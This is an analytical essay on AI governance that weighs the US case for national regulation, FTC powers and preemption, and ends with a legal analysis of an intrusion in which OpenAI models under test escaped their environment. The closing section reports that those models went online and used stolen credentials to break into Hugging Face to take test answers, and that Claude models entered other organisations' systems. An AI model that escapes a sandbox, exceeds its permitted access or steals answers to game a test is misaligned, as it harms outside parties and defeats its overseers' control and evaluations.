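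Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the declaration under the title *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support "pro-growth" regulation, plan joint research on energy and semiconductors, and hope to export AI technology together. They do not mention the UN or international oversight. But according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said at the same event that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" in bodies such as the UN. Signing the declaration does not imply agreement with him. Norway, Finland, Germany and Singapore are members of Pax Silica, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), and the leaders of all four signed the September call. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics find the initiative non-binding,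 unfocused and centred on the United States.

Helberg has said more than any other official about where Washington does want to work with other countries. In the appearance that Nextgov covered earlier that month, he described the task as identifying "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination", such as cyberattacks and deepfakes. At the Pax Silica summit he told reporters that the administration views danger "in a practical way", as threats to infrastructure and computer security. This test covers even attacks that no human planned, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which was a cybersecurity incident in the ordinary sense. It leaves out harms that have not happened yet, which are the ones supporters of a treaty most want to prepare for.

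### The case for national regulation

American officials have set out their reasons across several speeches, which together make a more careful argument than "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" suggests.

The argument for national regulation begins with the expertise of existing regulators, because people mostly use AI to do things that governments already regulate. In 2020 the first Trump administration gave agencies ten principles for regulating AI. Lynne Parker, then a White House technology official, said the Department of Transportation would apply them to drones and the Food and Drug Administration to medical devices, as Axios' *White House pushes light-touch regulation for AI* reported. A program that misreads X-rays fails as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration employs people who can judge that. The American judge Frank Easterbrook made the general point about the internet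 in 1996. He said a course on "the law of the horse" would collect cases about horse sales, kicks and racing licences but teach students very little, because the principles come from the law of contracts and injuries.

Supporters of national regulation also argue that domestic agencies are more accountable than international bodies. A company that an American agency treats unfairly can sue it. Congress can cut the agency's budget, and voters can replace the president who appointed its head, but they can't vote out the staff of an international body. Kratsios went further in New Delhi, saying that centralised control in the name of safety increases the danger that governments will use AI for tyranny. On this view, spreading power over AI among many governments is itself a safeguard.

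International bodies are also slow, and rivals can steer them. Governments first met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, and Guterres was still asking for controls in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement that month to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to host in Shanghai. An American official therefore has reason to expect China to have a large say in any global regulator. But the same facts can also support greater US involvement, because a country that takes little part in a body does little to stop others from steering it. The United States sent only a White House adviser to the UN's first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026.

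Binding rules written early may also make mistakes hard to correct. The Next Web, which otherwise criticized the American position, warned that people would design institutions around a technology nobody understands, staff them for conditions that will have changed, and then find them slow to correct. There is some evidence of this in Europe, where the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and agreed this summer to postpone the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Amending a treaty among many countries would usually take longer. Kratsios adds that rules aimed at speculative risks protect large companies, which can afford to comply, and keep poorer countries out of the AI economy. He cites nuclear power as a warning because he thinks the world gave up its benefits out of fear.

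Finally, supporters say existing law covers most of the harm from AI. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI from outside the government, told the G20 ministers that there is already "a thicket of laws that apply to AI".

These arguments still allow for regulation. Kratsios told G7 ministers that the benefits of AI "will not be fully realized by complete de-regulation", as Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported. The conclusion is that nations should write whatever rules they need, starting from their existing laws.

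Outside government, the closest supporter of the whole argument is probably Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In 2023 he argued that a worldwide AI regulator would be impractical and that its powers could themselves be dangerous. Other scholars accept some of the argument's premises but reject its conclusion. Huw Roberts and three co-authors wrote in the journal *International Affairs* in 2024 that a new central body for AI was not feasible in the near term. They recommended strengthening existing international institutions, which is not what Kratsios wants.

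### Sovereignty

Kratsios speaks of international governance as a sacrifice of self-determination. The oldest objection to this view is that a state exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty. Germany made a similar argument to his in 1923, after refusing to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open, but Germany said that a treaty could not take away its sovereign right to stay neutral in other countries' wars. The Permanent Court of International Justice disagreed, writing that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

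Defenders of the American position can reply that a state consents once and then lives with the institution for decades. Under presidents of both parties, the United States complained that the World Trade Organization's appeals judges were inventing duties that members had never accepted. It blocked new appointments until, at the end of 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. Whether or not the complaint was fair, the problem is real, and an AI agency with power to interpret its own mandate could repeat it. But this is a reason to be careful about which powers an agency gets. It is a much stronger argument against open-ended authority than against a short list of fixed duties with a right to withdraw, such as Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

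Another difficulty is whose sovereignty the policy protects. Kratsios told governments in New Delhi that real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best technology, and said of the infrastructure American companies would build for them, "They build it; it's yours." Helberg prefers "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. Neither idea includes a secure supply of the technology. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from its two newest models. Cameron Kerry argued in Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the administration could hardly export American AI while refusing foreigners the most advanced models.

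The State Department told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technology "are not mutually exclusive". That may be true for the United States, but customers lost access. A better answer is that a safety treaty would not have helped them either. States usually keep the right to restrict exports for their own security and would probably insist on it for AI, so the June episode doesn't show that countries need such a treaty. But it does show that "local" governance means much less in a country that rents its models from abroad, because the regulator there can refuse a model but cannot compel access to one.

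### Expertise

The drone and the medical device are the easy cases for regulation by sector. A single frontier model can read X-rays, help decide on loans and look for weaknesses in computer networks. A flaw from its training may affect all three uses, but each regulator sees only the use in its own field. If a model deceives its testers before it is put to use, it isn't clear which sector the deception falls under. TechRepublic complained that the Carolina approach leaves the burden with agencies "ill-equipped for autonomous systems".

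Supporters can point out that the ministers allowed for new rules where existing law leaves a gap, which a government could read as permission to regulate frontier models directly. It could also keep its sector regulators and give them a technical centre to consult. On the day the G20 adopted the principles, Axios reported that administration officials were still debating whether to create an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, funded by brokers, that polices them under government supervision. Sacks opposes the idea. If the White House creates such a body, it will have conceded most of the objection, at least for the largest models.

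A more basic weakness of the expertise premise is that it explains why a drone regulator should handle drones, but not why drone regulators in different countries shouldn't be bound by common rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration knows a great deal about aircraft, and it works under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a treaty through which states set common standards for civil aviation, while American inspectors still carry out the inspections. Financial regulators also pool their knowledge through the Financial Stability Board, which has no binding powers. In the week of the Chapel Hill meeting, its chair told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability, according to The Next Web.

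A defender might answer that engineers agree on what makes an aircraft safe, while nobody has comparable knowledge of AI models. This is a fair answer, but a defender who gives it can no longer argue that national agencies already have the expertise, only that it is too early for anyone to write binding rules.

### Prematurity

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, governments can still change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and changing it is expensive. American officials stress how little governments know early on. The UN's scientific panel stressed the later problem in its first report this summer, saying that policymakers need evidence but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

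The panel also found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. If that trend continued through a three-year treaty negotiation, which is uncertain, there would be about five doublings at the slower rate and nine at the faster. Agents would then handle tasks about 35 to 500 times larger at the end of the talks than at the start. This figure alone can't settle the dispute over the American position, because it lends some support to both sides. Critics will say that governments should therefore start now, while defenders will say that whatever diplomats wrote in the first year would be useless by the third.

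Much depends on whether a treaty can change after states have joined it, and some can. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, while scientists were still arguing about what caused the hole over Antarctica. The parties can tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote, which binds all of them without another round of ratification, and they have done so several times. Ronald Reagan's administration helped negotiate the protocol, and the US Senate approved it with no votes against.

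Chemists could list and measure the substances to be controlled, but nobody can yet measure how dangerous a model is with the same confidence. A treaty that adapts quickly also needs some group with authority to adapt it, which Kratsios objects to on grounds of sovereignty. If fixed rules are too rigid and flexible ones surrender control, no treaty design will be acceptable. A defender of his position who takes both objections seriously should be willing to consider agreements that expire. The United States and Russia gave their last nuclear arms treaty a term of ten years with one possible extension, so neither side had to trust an institution or accept the terms indefinitely.

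The premise is a strong argument against detailed technical limits, such as a cap on the size of models. It has less force against safeguards that require governments to know much less about AI, such as a promise to warn each other when something goes wrong.

### Telling other governments what not to build

Governments can consistently agree to govern AI separately, though it is odd to hold an international meeting, negotiate a text and send it to a summit of world leaders to argue that governance must be local. Kratsios seems to have expected this complaint. According to *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (Gökkoyun, 2026), a report for Turkey's Anadolu agency, he said in his opening speech that adopting the principles did not mean harmonising countries' legal systems or standardising their regulators, only recognising that they had aims in common and could share principles.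 This accurately describes the adopted principles, which are voluntary and create no institution.

It is less convincing about what the Americans did outside the text. The White House official who spoke to Reuters did not limit the request to international bodies. A parliament's decision that its country needs a dedicated AI regulator is local governance, and the United States went to Chapel Hill intending to argue against such decisions. Bloomberg reported that the administration was also using tariffs and other measures to press the European Union to ease digital rules that large American companies dislike.

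Defenders can say that the European rules fall mainly on American companies, that any government would object, and that trade pressure is an old practice nobody calls global governance. This is reasonable, but it defends an American interest rather than the principle that each country should decide for itself. The Next Web similarly noted that a country hosting most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than one hosting none. An argument can be correct even if it serves the people making it, but governments without developers of their own have good reason to check which of its premises apply to them.

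Virkkunen doubts that the quarrel between Washington and Brussels is as deep as both sides make it sound. "I don't see that this is so like black and white," she said in Axios' *EU tech chief*, an interview from Chapel Hill. She thinks the two often arrive at very similar guardrails for very similar concerns, though the American ones tend to come through court cases or, Axios added, state laws. Her best example is testing before release. The EU is drawing up a framework for it, and the Trump administration already has a voluntary one that may give officials up to 30 days with a model before its public release. Altman said the government had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model this way. The process was voluntary, he told Axios, "but we of course did it".

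If she is right, supporters of national regulation can say that two very different legal systems reached similar results without a treaty, and their critics can say that a common rule would therefore require little change from the United States. But she is describing similar concerns more than similar powers. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the AI Act, while an American developer could decline the 30-day review without breaking any law. American courts usually impose guardrails only after someone has been hurt. State guardrails may not last, because Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

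## The Federal Trade Commission and reliance on existing regulators

The Carolina Principles left every G20 member free to set up an AI regulator, but the Trump administration had already asked Congress not to set one up in the United States. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 20 March, advised against any new federal agency with the power to write rules for AI. Officials wanted Congress to rely on regulators that already know their sectors, and on standards that industry takes the lead in writing. The framework is a list of requests to legislators and has no legal force. Most concern children, electricity bills, copyright, free speech and jobs. One deals directly with frontier models, asking Congress to make sure that national security agencies can understand the models' capabilities and have plans for any dangers.

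The officials also asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their general laws against fraud and child abuse, their control over where data centres go, and their rules for their own use of AI. They would lose the power to regulate AI development, or to penalise a developer when someone else breaks the law with its model. If Congress granted both requests, only agencies whose statutes Congress wrote for other purposes could regulate how companies build models.

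Supporters of federal preemption worry about the cost of complying with fifty different sets of state rules. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety alone. Opponents worry about losing state protections. In *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People*, the privacy group EPIC objects that the exceptions to preemption don't mention the privacy and AI laws that states are passing to deal with new risks. California's 2025 law on frontier models is the obvious example. It regulates AI development, and it is one of the few American laws that make the largest developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state.

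The officials justify overruling the states on the grounds that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. Supporters of international rules similarly argue that separate national rulebooks are a poor fit for a technology that crosses borders. A good reply to this comparison is that Washington has an authority over California that the UN lacks over Washington, because the fifty states share an elected legislature and the world's countries do not. But that argument is about who has the authority to make common rules, and anyone who makes it concedes that common rules can be useful. This concession makes Kratsios's claim that AI governance "must be local" harder to defend.

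### The December order and the response in Congress

The framework began with an executive order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump told two advisers to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, except those on child safety and some other subjects. Without waiting for Congress to pass it, he also directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and make states with such laws ineligible for some broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, was to explain when its own statute overrides state law. Trump had to look for grounds for preemption in existing statutes because a president cannot preempt state law by executive order.

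Congress has not passed the law he wants. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed later that year, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

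In September, senators went further with a draft that would also override state laws, but would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Such a law would fit the position that domestic agencies should govern AI, but passing it would amount to admitting that their existing authority is not enough. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that this could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws.

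### What the FTC can forbid

Until Congress acts, federal oversight of AI depends largely on how far existing statutes cover it. The FTC is a good test case because its main power covers most of the economy, with a few exceptions such as banks and non-profits. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", with separate legal tests for unfairness and deception.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone.

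The FTC can treat a practice as unfair, even if it involves no deception, when the agency shows that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Congress wrote this test into the statute in 1994, after a long dispute over the extent of the agency's powers. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes how the FTC proposed limits on advertising sugary food to children in 1978 and Congress cut back its powers. The FTC applied the unfairness test to AI in 2023, when it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly marked customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology.

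The penalties are weaker than the prohibitions, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can get an order and then fine the company for breaking it. In 2021 the Supreme Court removed the agency's main way of recovering consumers' money directly through the courts, so it now depends more on settlements and on a slower procedure for dishonest conduct. Its most unusual remedy is to make a company delete an algorithm, as it did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app that had trained facial recognition on users' pictures without proper consent.

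### The AI cases since 2024

| Matter | What the FTC alleged or asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, September 2024 | It sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it matched a human one | $193,000; final order in February 2025 |
| Rytr, September 2024 | Its writing tool could generate fake reviews | Final order in December 2024; the FTC cancelled it a year later |
| Workado, April 2025 | It claimed 98 per cent accuracy for a detector of AI text that scored 53 per cent in a test | Final order in August 2025; no payment |
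| Companion chatbots, September 2025 | Seven companies had to explain how they test for and limit harm to children | A study, which by itself imposes no safeguards |
| Cox Media Group and two partners, May 2026 | They sold an AI advertising service that did not exist as described | $930,000; final orders in August 2026 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and others, summer 2026 | Possible harm to consumers from their technology | Investigation still open in late October |

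The first two cases were among five that the FTC announced on 25 September 2024 as Operation AI Comply. The other three were against people who sold online business schemes by promising income from AI. The FTC alleged that one of these schemes, Ascend, had taken at least $25 million. The schemes used AI mostly as a sales pitch and would have worked with another buzzword.

The Rytr case is the most revealing because the FTC's complaint was about what users might do with a tool. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, voted against the complaint, arguing that a tool isn't illegal just because someone could use it for fraud. In July 2025, the AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC orders that unduly burden AI innovation. That December, the commission, now chaired by Ferguson, cancelled the Rytr order. The complaint had not identified anyone deceived by a review written with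 Rytr, so Ferguson had a point about the evidence. But the decision makes it much harder for the commission to hold a developer responsible for what its customers do with a model.

The seven companies in the chatbot inquiry were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used a power that lets it demand written answers from companies without suspecting them of wrongdoing. It can use what it learns in a report or a later case.

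On 1 July 2026 the commission proposed the policy statement on AI that Trump had ordered, more than three months after his deadline. Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026) notes that earlier initiatives had mostly dealt with false claims about what AI products can do. The new theory is that people expect accurate answers from a chatbot, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the answers towards some other goal. In the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the commissioners name Colorado's AI law as a possible motive for such steering and write that complying with a state law is no defence. They add that a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims.

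That last concession damages the argument for preemption. Unless Congress has said otherwise, a federal statute usually displaces a state law only where a company cannot obey both, or where the state law obstructs what Congress intended. A company that followed Colorado's law and told its users so might well obey both. Techdirt objects that the FTC has not identified a single deceived consumer, and that what the agency calls steering is editing, which the First Amendment protects. The digital rights group EFF wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). The White House itself had asked Congress in March to stop federal agencies from dictating what AI platforms tell people.

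On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies since the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Two weeks after confirming the investigation, the agency sent each of them a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, more than 50 pages long. It asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

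### One case from complaint to order

The Cox Media Group case shows how the process works when the parties settle. In 2023 Cox, a media company based in Atlanta, began selling small businesses a service called Active Listening. PPC Land's *FTC orders Cox Media Group to pay $880,000* names MindSift, a small firm in New Hampshire, as the service's supplier. According to the sales pitch, an algorithm listened to conversations through people's smart devices and sent them matching local advertisements. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that Cox and its partners were reselling email lists from data brokers at a high markup. It also alleged that they told customers the people supposedly overheard had opted in, when at most those people had clicked through an app's terms of service.

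The commissioners voted 2-0 to issue complaints against Cox, MindSift and a third firm, a step that requires only "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. The companies had already agreed to settle, so the FTC announced the complaints and proposed orders together on 21 May 2026. Cox was to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each, with the money going to Cox's customers. After a 30-day public comment period, the FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August. They last for 20 years, and none of the companies admitted wrongdoing, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*. The orders bar the companies from misrepresenting their advertising services or their use of voice data, and each violation could cost up to $53,088.

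The settlement took about three months to become final, and Cox's customers stand to get some money back. Existing law works for this sort of harm, but this was an easy case, with a false claim, paying customers and an American company that could afford to settle. It still took about three years from the first sales to the order.

### Which harms existing law reaches

Sacks was largely right to tell the G20 ministers that many laws already apply to AI, if one counts harms by how often they happen. Existing statutes and agencies cover fraud, false advertising, discrimination in lending and faulty medical devices, whether or not AI is involved. The FTC can also act when a chatbot injures a child, if it can show that the company misled people or that the injury meets the unfairness test.

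An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into someone else's computers is a harder case for the FTC, because the victim may never have bought anything from the developer. The FTC could instead accuse the developer of deceiving its customers. If a company advertised safeguards it did not have, and customers chose its products partly for that reason, the false claim is illegal whatever the agent did. This is presumably why the FTC wants marketing materials in an investigation of security incidents.

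The FTC could also bring an unfairness claim, which does not require the injured people to be the company's customers. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against Accusearch, a company that sold the private telephone records of people who had never dealt with it. The FTC would still need to show substantial injury to consumers, such as the exposure of their personal data, and damage to another company's servers might not be enough.

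If the FTC won a case against an AI developer, it would still have to decide what to order the company to do. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to keep its data reasonably secure, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order to develop AI "safely" would probably fail for the same reason. The FTC would have to list specific measures, and engineers do not yet agree on which ones are sufficient.

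The law barely applies to weapons misuse. Someone who gets a model's help with a biological weapon has not been misled, and the victims are the general public. Criminal law covers the person who builds the weapon. To act against the developer, the FTC would probably have to argue that supplying the tool was unfair, and this commission rejected a milder version of that argument in Rytr.

The FTC would find it even harder to address loss of control before anyone gets hurt. The words "likely to cause" allow it to act early, and its policy since 1980 has treated a significant risk of concrete harm as a substantial injury. But it would have to persuade a judge that the harm was likely, which experts dispute, and that the danger outweighed the model's benefits. It would also have to know about the model, but developers don't need its permission to train one, and Section 5 does not require them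 to report their test results.

In October, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials whose leaders include Ferguson, announced that all AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. The group has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Unless another law or a contract requires a report, a company that didn't report an incident would be more likely to anger the government than to face a penalty.

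Existing law covers most of the harms that AI causes now, but very little of what Amodei and Bengio discussed at the Security Council. The argument for governing AI through domestic agencies holds only if existing law covers both or Congress fills the gap.

Some of these problems don't arise when a regulator approves products before sale, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with new drugs and high-risk medical devices. The company has to produce the evidence, so the agency doesn't have to discover dangers itself. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, and since 2024 it has had guidance for approving certain later changes to them in advance. But most AI devices go through a lighter process, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's authority also depends on what the maker intends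 the product for, so a program sold for reading X-rays is a medical device, but a general chatbot that people ask about their X-rays usually is not. Congress could require similar approval for frontier AI, but the FDA can't simply extend its own system to cover it.

### Foreign sellers and foreign victims

American consumer law addresses some cross-border risk. Congress passed the US SAFE WEB Act in 2006 because the FTC could not easily pursue fraud across borders. The Act confirms that the agency can pursue foreign conduct that causes reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States. The agency can also pursue conduct that harms only foreigners, if a material part of that conduct took place in the United States, and can obtain compensation for the victims.

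This second power is wider than critics of national regulation tend to assume. When OpenAI's agent got into the Australian health database, much of the company's own conduct presumably took place in the United States. If Australians had suffered an injury that Section 5 covers, the FTC could in principle have acted for them, though it has no duty to do so.

A judgment against a foreign company is of little use if its money and documents are also abroad. Courts generally don't enforce another country's regulatory penalties, and an American subpoena may have no force where the witnesses live. The SAFE WEB Act therefore lets the FTC share confidential files with foreign agencies and use its investigative powers on their behalf, in the hope that they will do the same.

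The FTC used these powers after hackers published data in 2015 on 36 million users of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. The site's owner was in Toronto, and the FTC worked with privacy regulators in Canada and Australia. The company settled with the FTC and several American states the next year for $1.6 million. Supporters of the domestic-agency position can fairly cite this as cross-border enforcement without a global regulator. But it depended on a friendly government and a company that wanted to keep its American customers. The FTC would have little such leverage over a developer that gives its model away from a hostile country.

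The Act expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it, as it has done twice. If it lapses, the FTC will lose much of its power to exchange evidence with foreign agencies. A treaty could oblige those agencies to respond to the FTC's requests, though the FTC would still need to work with them.

### Staff and independence

In May 2025 FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told a House committee that he planned to reduce the agency's staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100. The staff also review mergers and pursue ordinary scams, and few have trained an AI model. The agency can hire outside experts, but it would be regulating companies that spend far more on a single model than it spends in a year.

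The commission has also lost the independence from the White House that Congress gave it in 1914. No more than three of its five commissioners may belong to the same party, and a president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democrats without giving any of these reasons. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power and that the president must be able to remove its members at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

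The ruling strengthens the argument that domestic agencies answer to voters, because the president now has full control over the FTC. It also gives companies and foreign governments less reason to trust that the agency decides cases on the evidence. Ferguson now helps to lead a White House task force on AI while his agency investigates OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trump has attacked Anthropic by name. Both companies received demands for documents, so the investigation is not obviously a punishment for Anthropic, but no Democratic commissioner remains to dissent if it becomes one.

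The same would probably be true of any new regulator. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress likely can't stop the president from firing members of a commission that makes rules for companies or takes them to court. If Congress adopts senators' proposal to let a regulator block unsafe models, the president will probably be able to fire whoever holds that power. Congress could still require a minimum number of members, or a supermajority vote, before the agency acts.

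State attorneys general don't answer to the president. On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of them sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The White House framework would still allow such cases, but it would not let states regulate how OpenAI builds its models.

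## The Hugging Face intrusion, the Justice Department and the European Commission

Over a few days in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clément Delangue, later spoke at the Security Council. This is the best-known of the security incidents behind the FTC's investigation. It is a good test of Trump's slogan "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" because the Justice Department has for decades prosecuted people for breaking into computers, and OpenAI has admitted what its models did.

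### The intrusion

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI gave them a set of exercises, switched off safeguards that normally block such work, and ran them in a test environment with almost no connection to the outside. OpenAI (2026) says the models found a way on to the internet and worked out that Hugging Face might be storing the answers. They then broke into its live systems and took them. KQED noted that the models had been told to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

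California's attorney general later alleged that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing material. The models also got into four accounts on other online services. The damage was small for an attack of that size, apparently because the models were seeking only test answers, whereas a criminal with the same tools would have sought more.

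Above the Law reported that Hugging Face stopped the attack by itself and contacted law enforcement. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in, but the company didn't know whose it was. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. OpenAI says its security team had spotted the activity internally, but according to Reuters reporting in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

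OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records, and at the end of July Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into three organisations' systems during tests. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. Two of the organisations had not noticed, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a client note from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

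The Hugging Face case is unusually well suited to a domestic agency. OpenAI is in San Francisco, and NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* describes Hugging Face as a New York company. Most of the evidence and witnesses are presumably in the United States too. If the Justice Department can't act here, it isn't because the case falls outside US jurisdiction.

### Access and authorization

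The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. The offence in the Act that best fits the intrusion is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. On 2 June 2026, five weeks before the models escaped, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the Act against anyone who uses AI to break into computers.

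Lack of authorization is the easy element to prove. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021 that part of the Act depends on whether the "gates" to a computer, or to an area within it, are up or down for a particular person. Anyone may download public files from Hugging Face, but the models used stolen credentials to reach parts of its systems that the company had closed to outsiders.

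It is less obvious who accessed those systems. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, considered a similar question that summer in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops for its users. The law professor Orin Kerr, in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026), had described the issue as whether an AI company commits a federal crime when a customer sends its agent to a site whose owner doesn't want it there. On 4 August the court held that Amazon was unlikely to win. The judges wrote that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

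This ruling helps developers whose customers misuse an agent, but it probably doesn't help OpenAI, because no customer was involved in the July test. OpenAI built the models, set the task and ran the agents in its own research environment, so if the user is the one who gains access, that user was OpenAI. The law firm Shumaker also stresses that the judges relied on how Perplexity's product worked, which was through an assistant running on the customer's own machine. They left open whether a company with more control over its agent could be the one gaining access.

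OpenAI's lawyers could reply that nobody at OpenAI chose to send an agent to Hugging Face, whereas Amazon's shoppers chose to send one to Amazon. If only the person who picks the destination counts as accessing it, nobody accessed Hugging Face in the legal sense. A judge might find that absurd, since someone plainly got in. But the reply is really about intent, and OpenAI has a much better argument on that question.

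### Who intended it

Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, put the question to lawyers and former officials, who disagreed widely. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, said he "would not be looking at" a charge under the current Act. The Department's charging policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. As far as anyone has shown, the staff running OpenAI's test believed the models could not reach Hugging Face.

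Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment with a confession in it. He is right about how the law would treat an employee's conduct. The Supreme Court decided in 1909 that a company can be guilty of crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, if they mean to benefit the company. An employee who stole answers to improve OpenAI's test results could make OpenAI guilty, even if the managers knew nothing.

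But under that rule, the criminal intent comes from a human being. An AI model isn't a legal person, and no court has held that its goals can count as anyone's criminal intent. Ohm's comparison is therefore better as an argument for changing the law than as a description of it. Congress could write such a rule, but Bailey doubted that an amendment aimed at these hacks would help much, because laws like this one are supposed to be neutral about technology.

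Cohen and her colleagues suggest a way around the problem. One part of the Act covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. They argue that a company may have been reckless if it disabled safeguards on a highly capable hacking model and left it any connection to the outside. Recklessness usually requires that someone knew of the risk, and some evidence suggests that OpenAI did. It saw warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and its own investigation found that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

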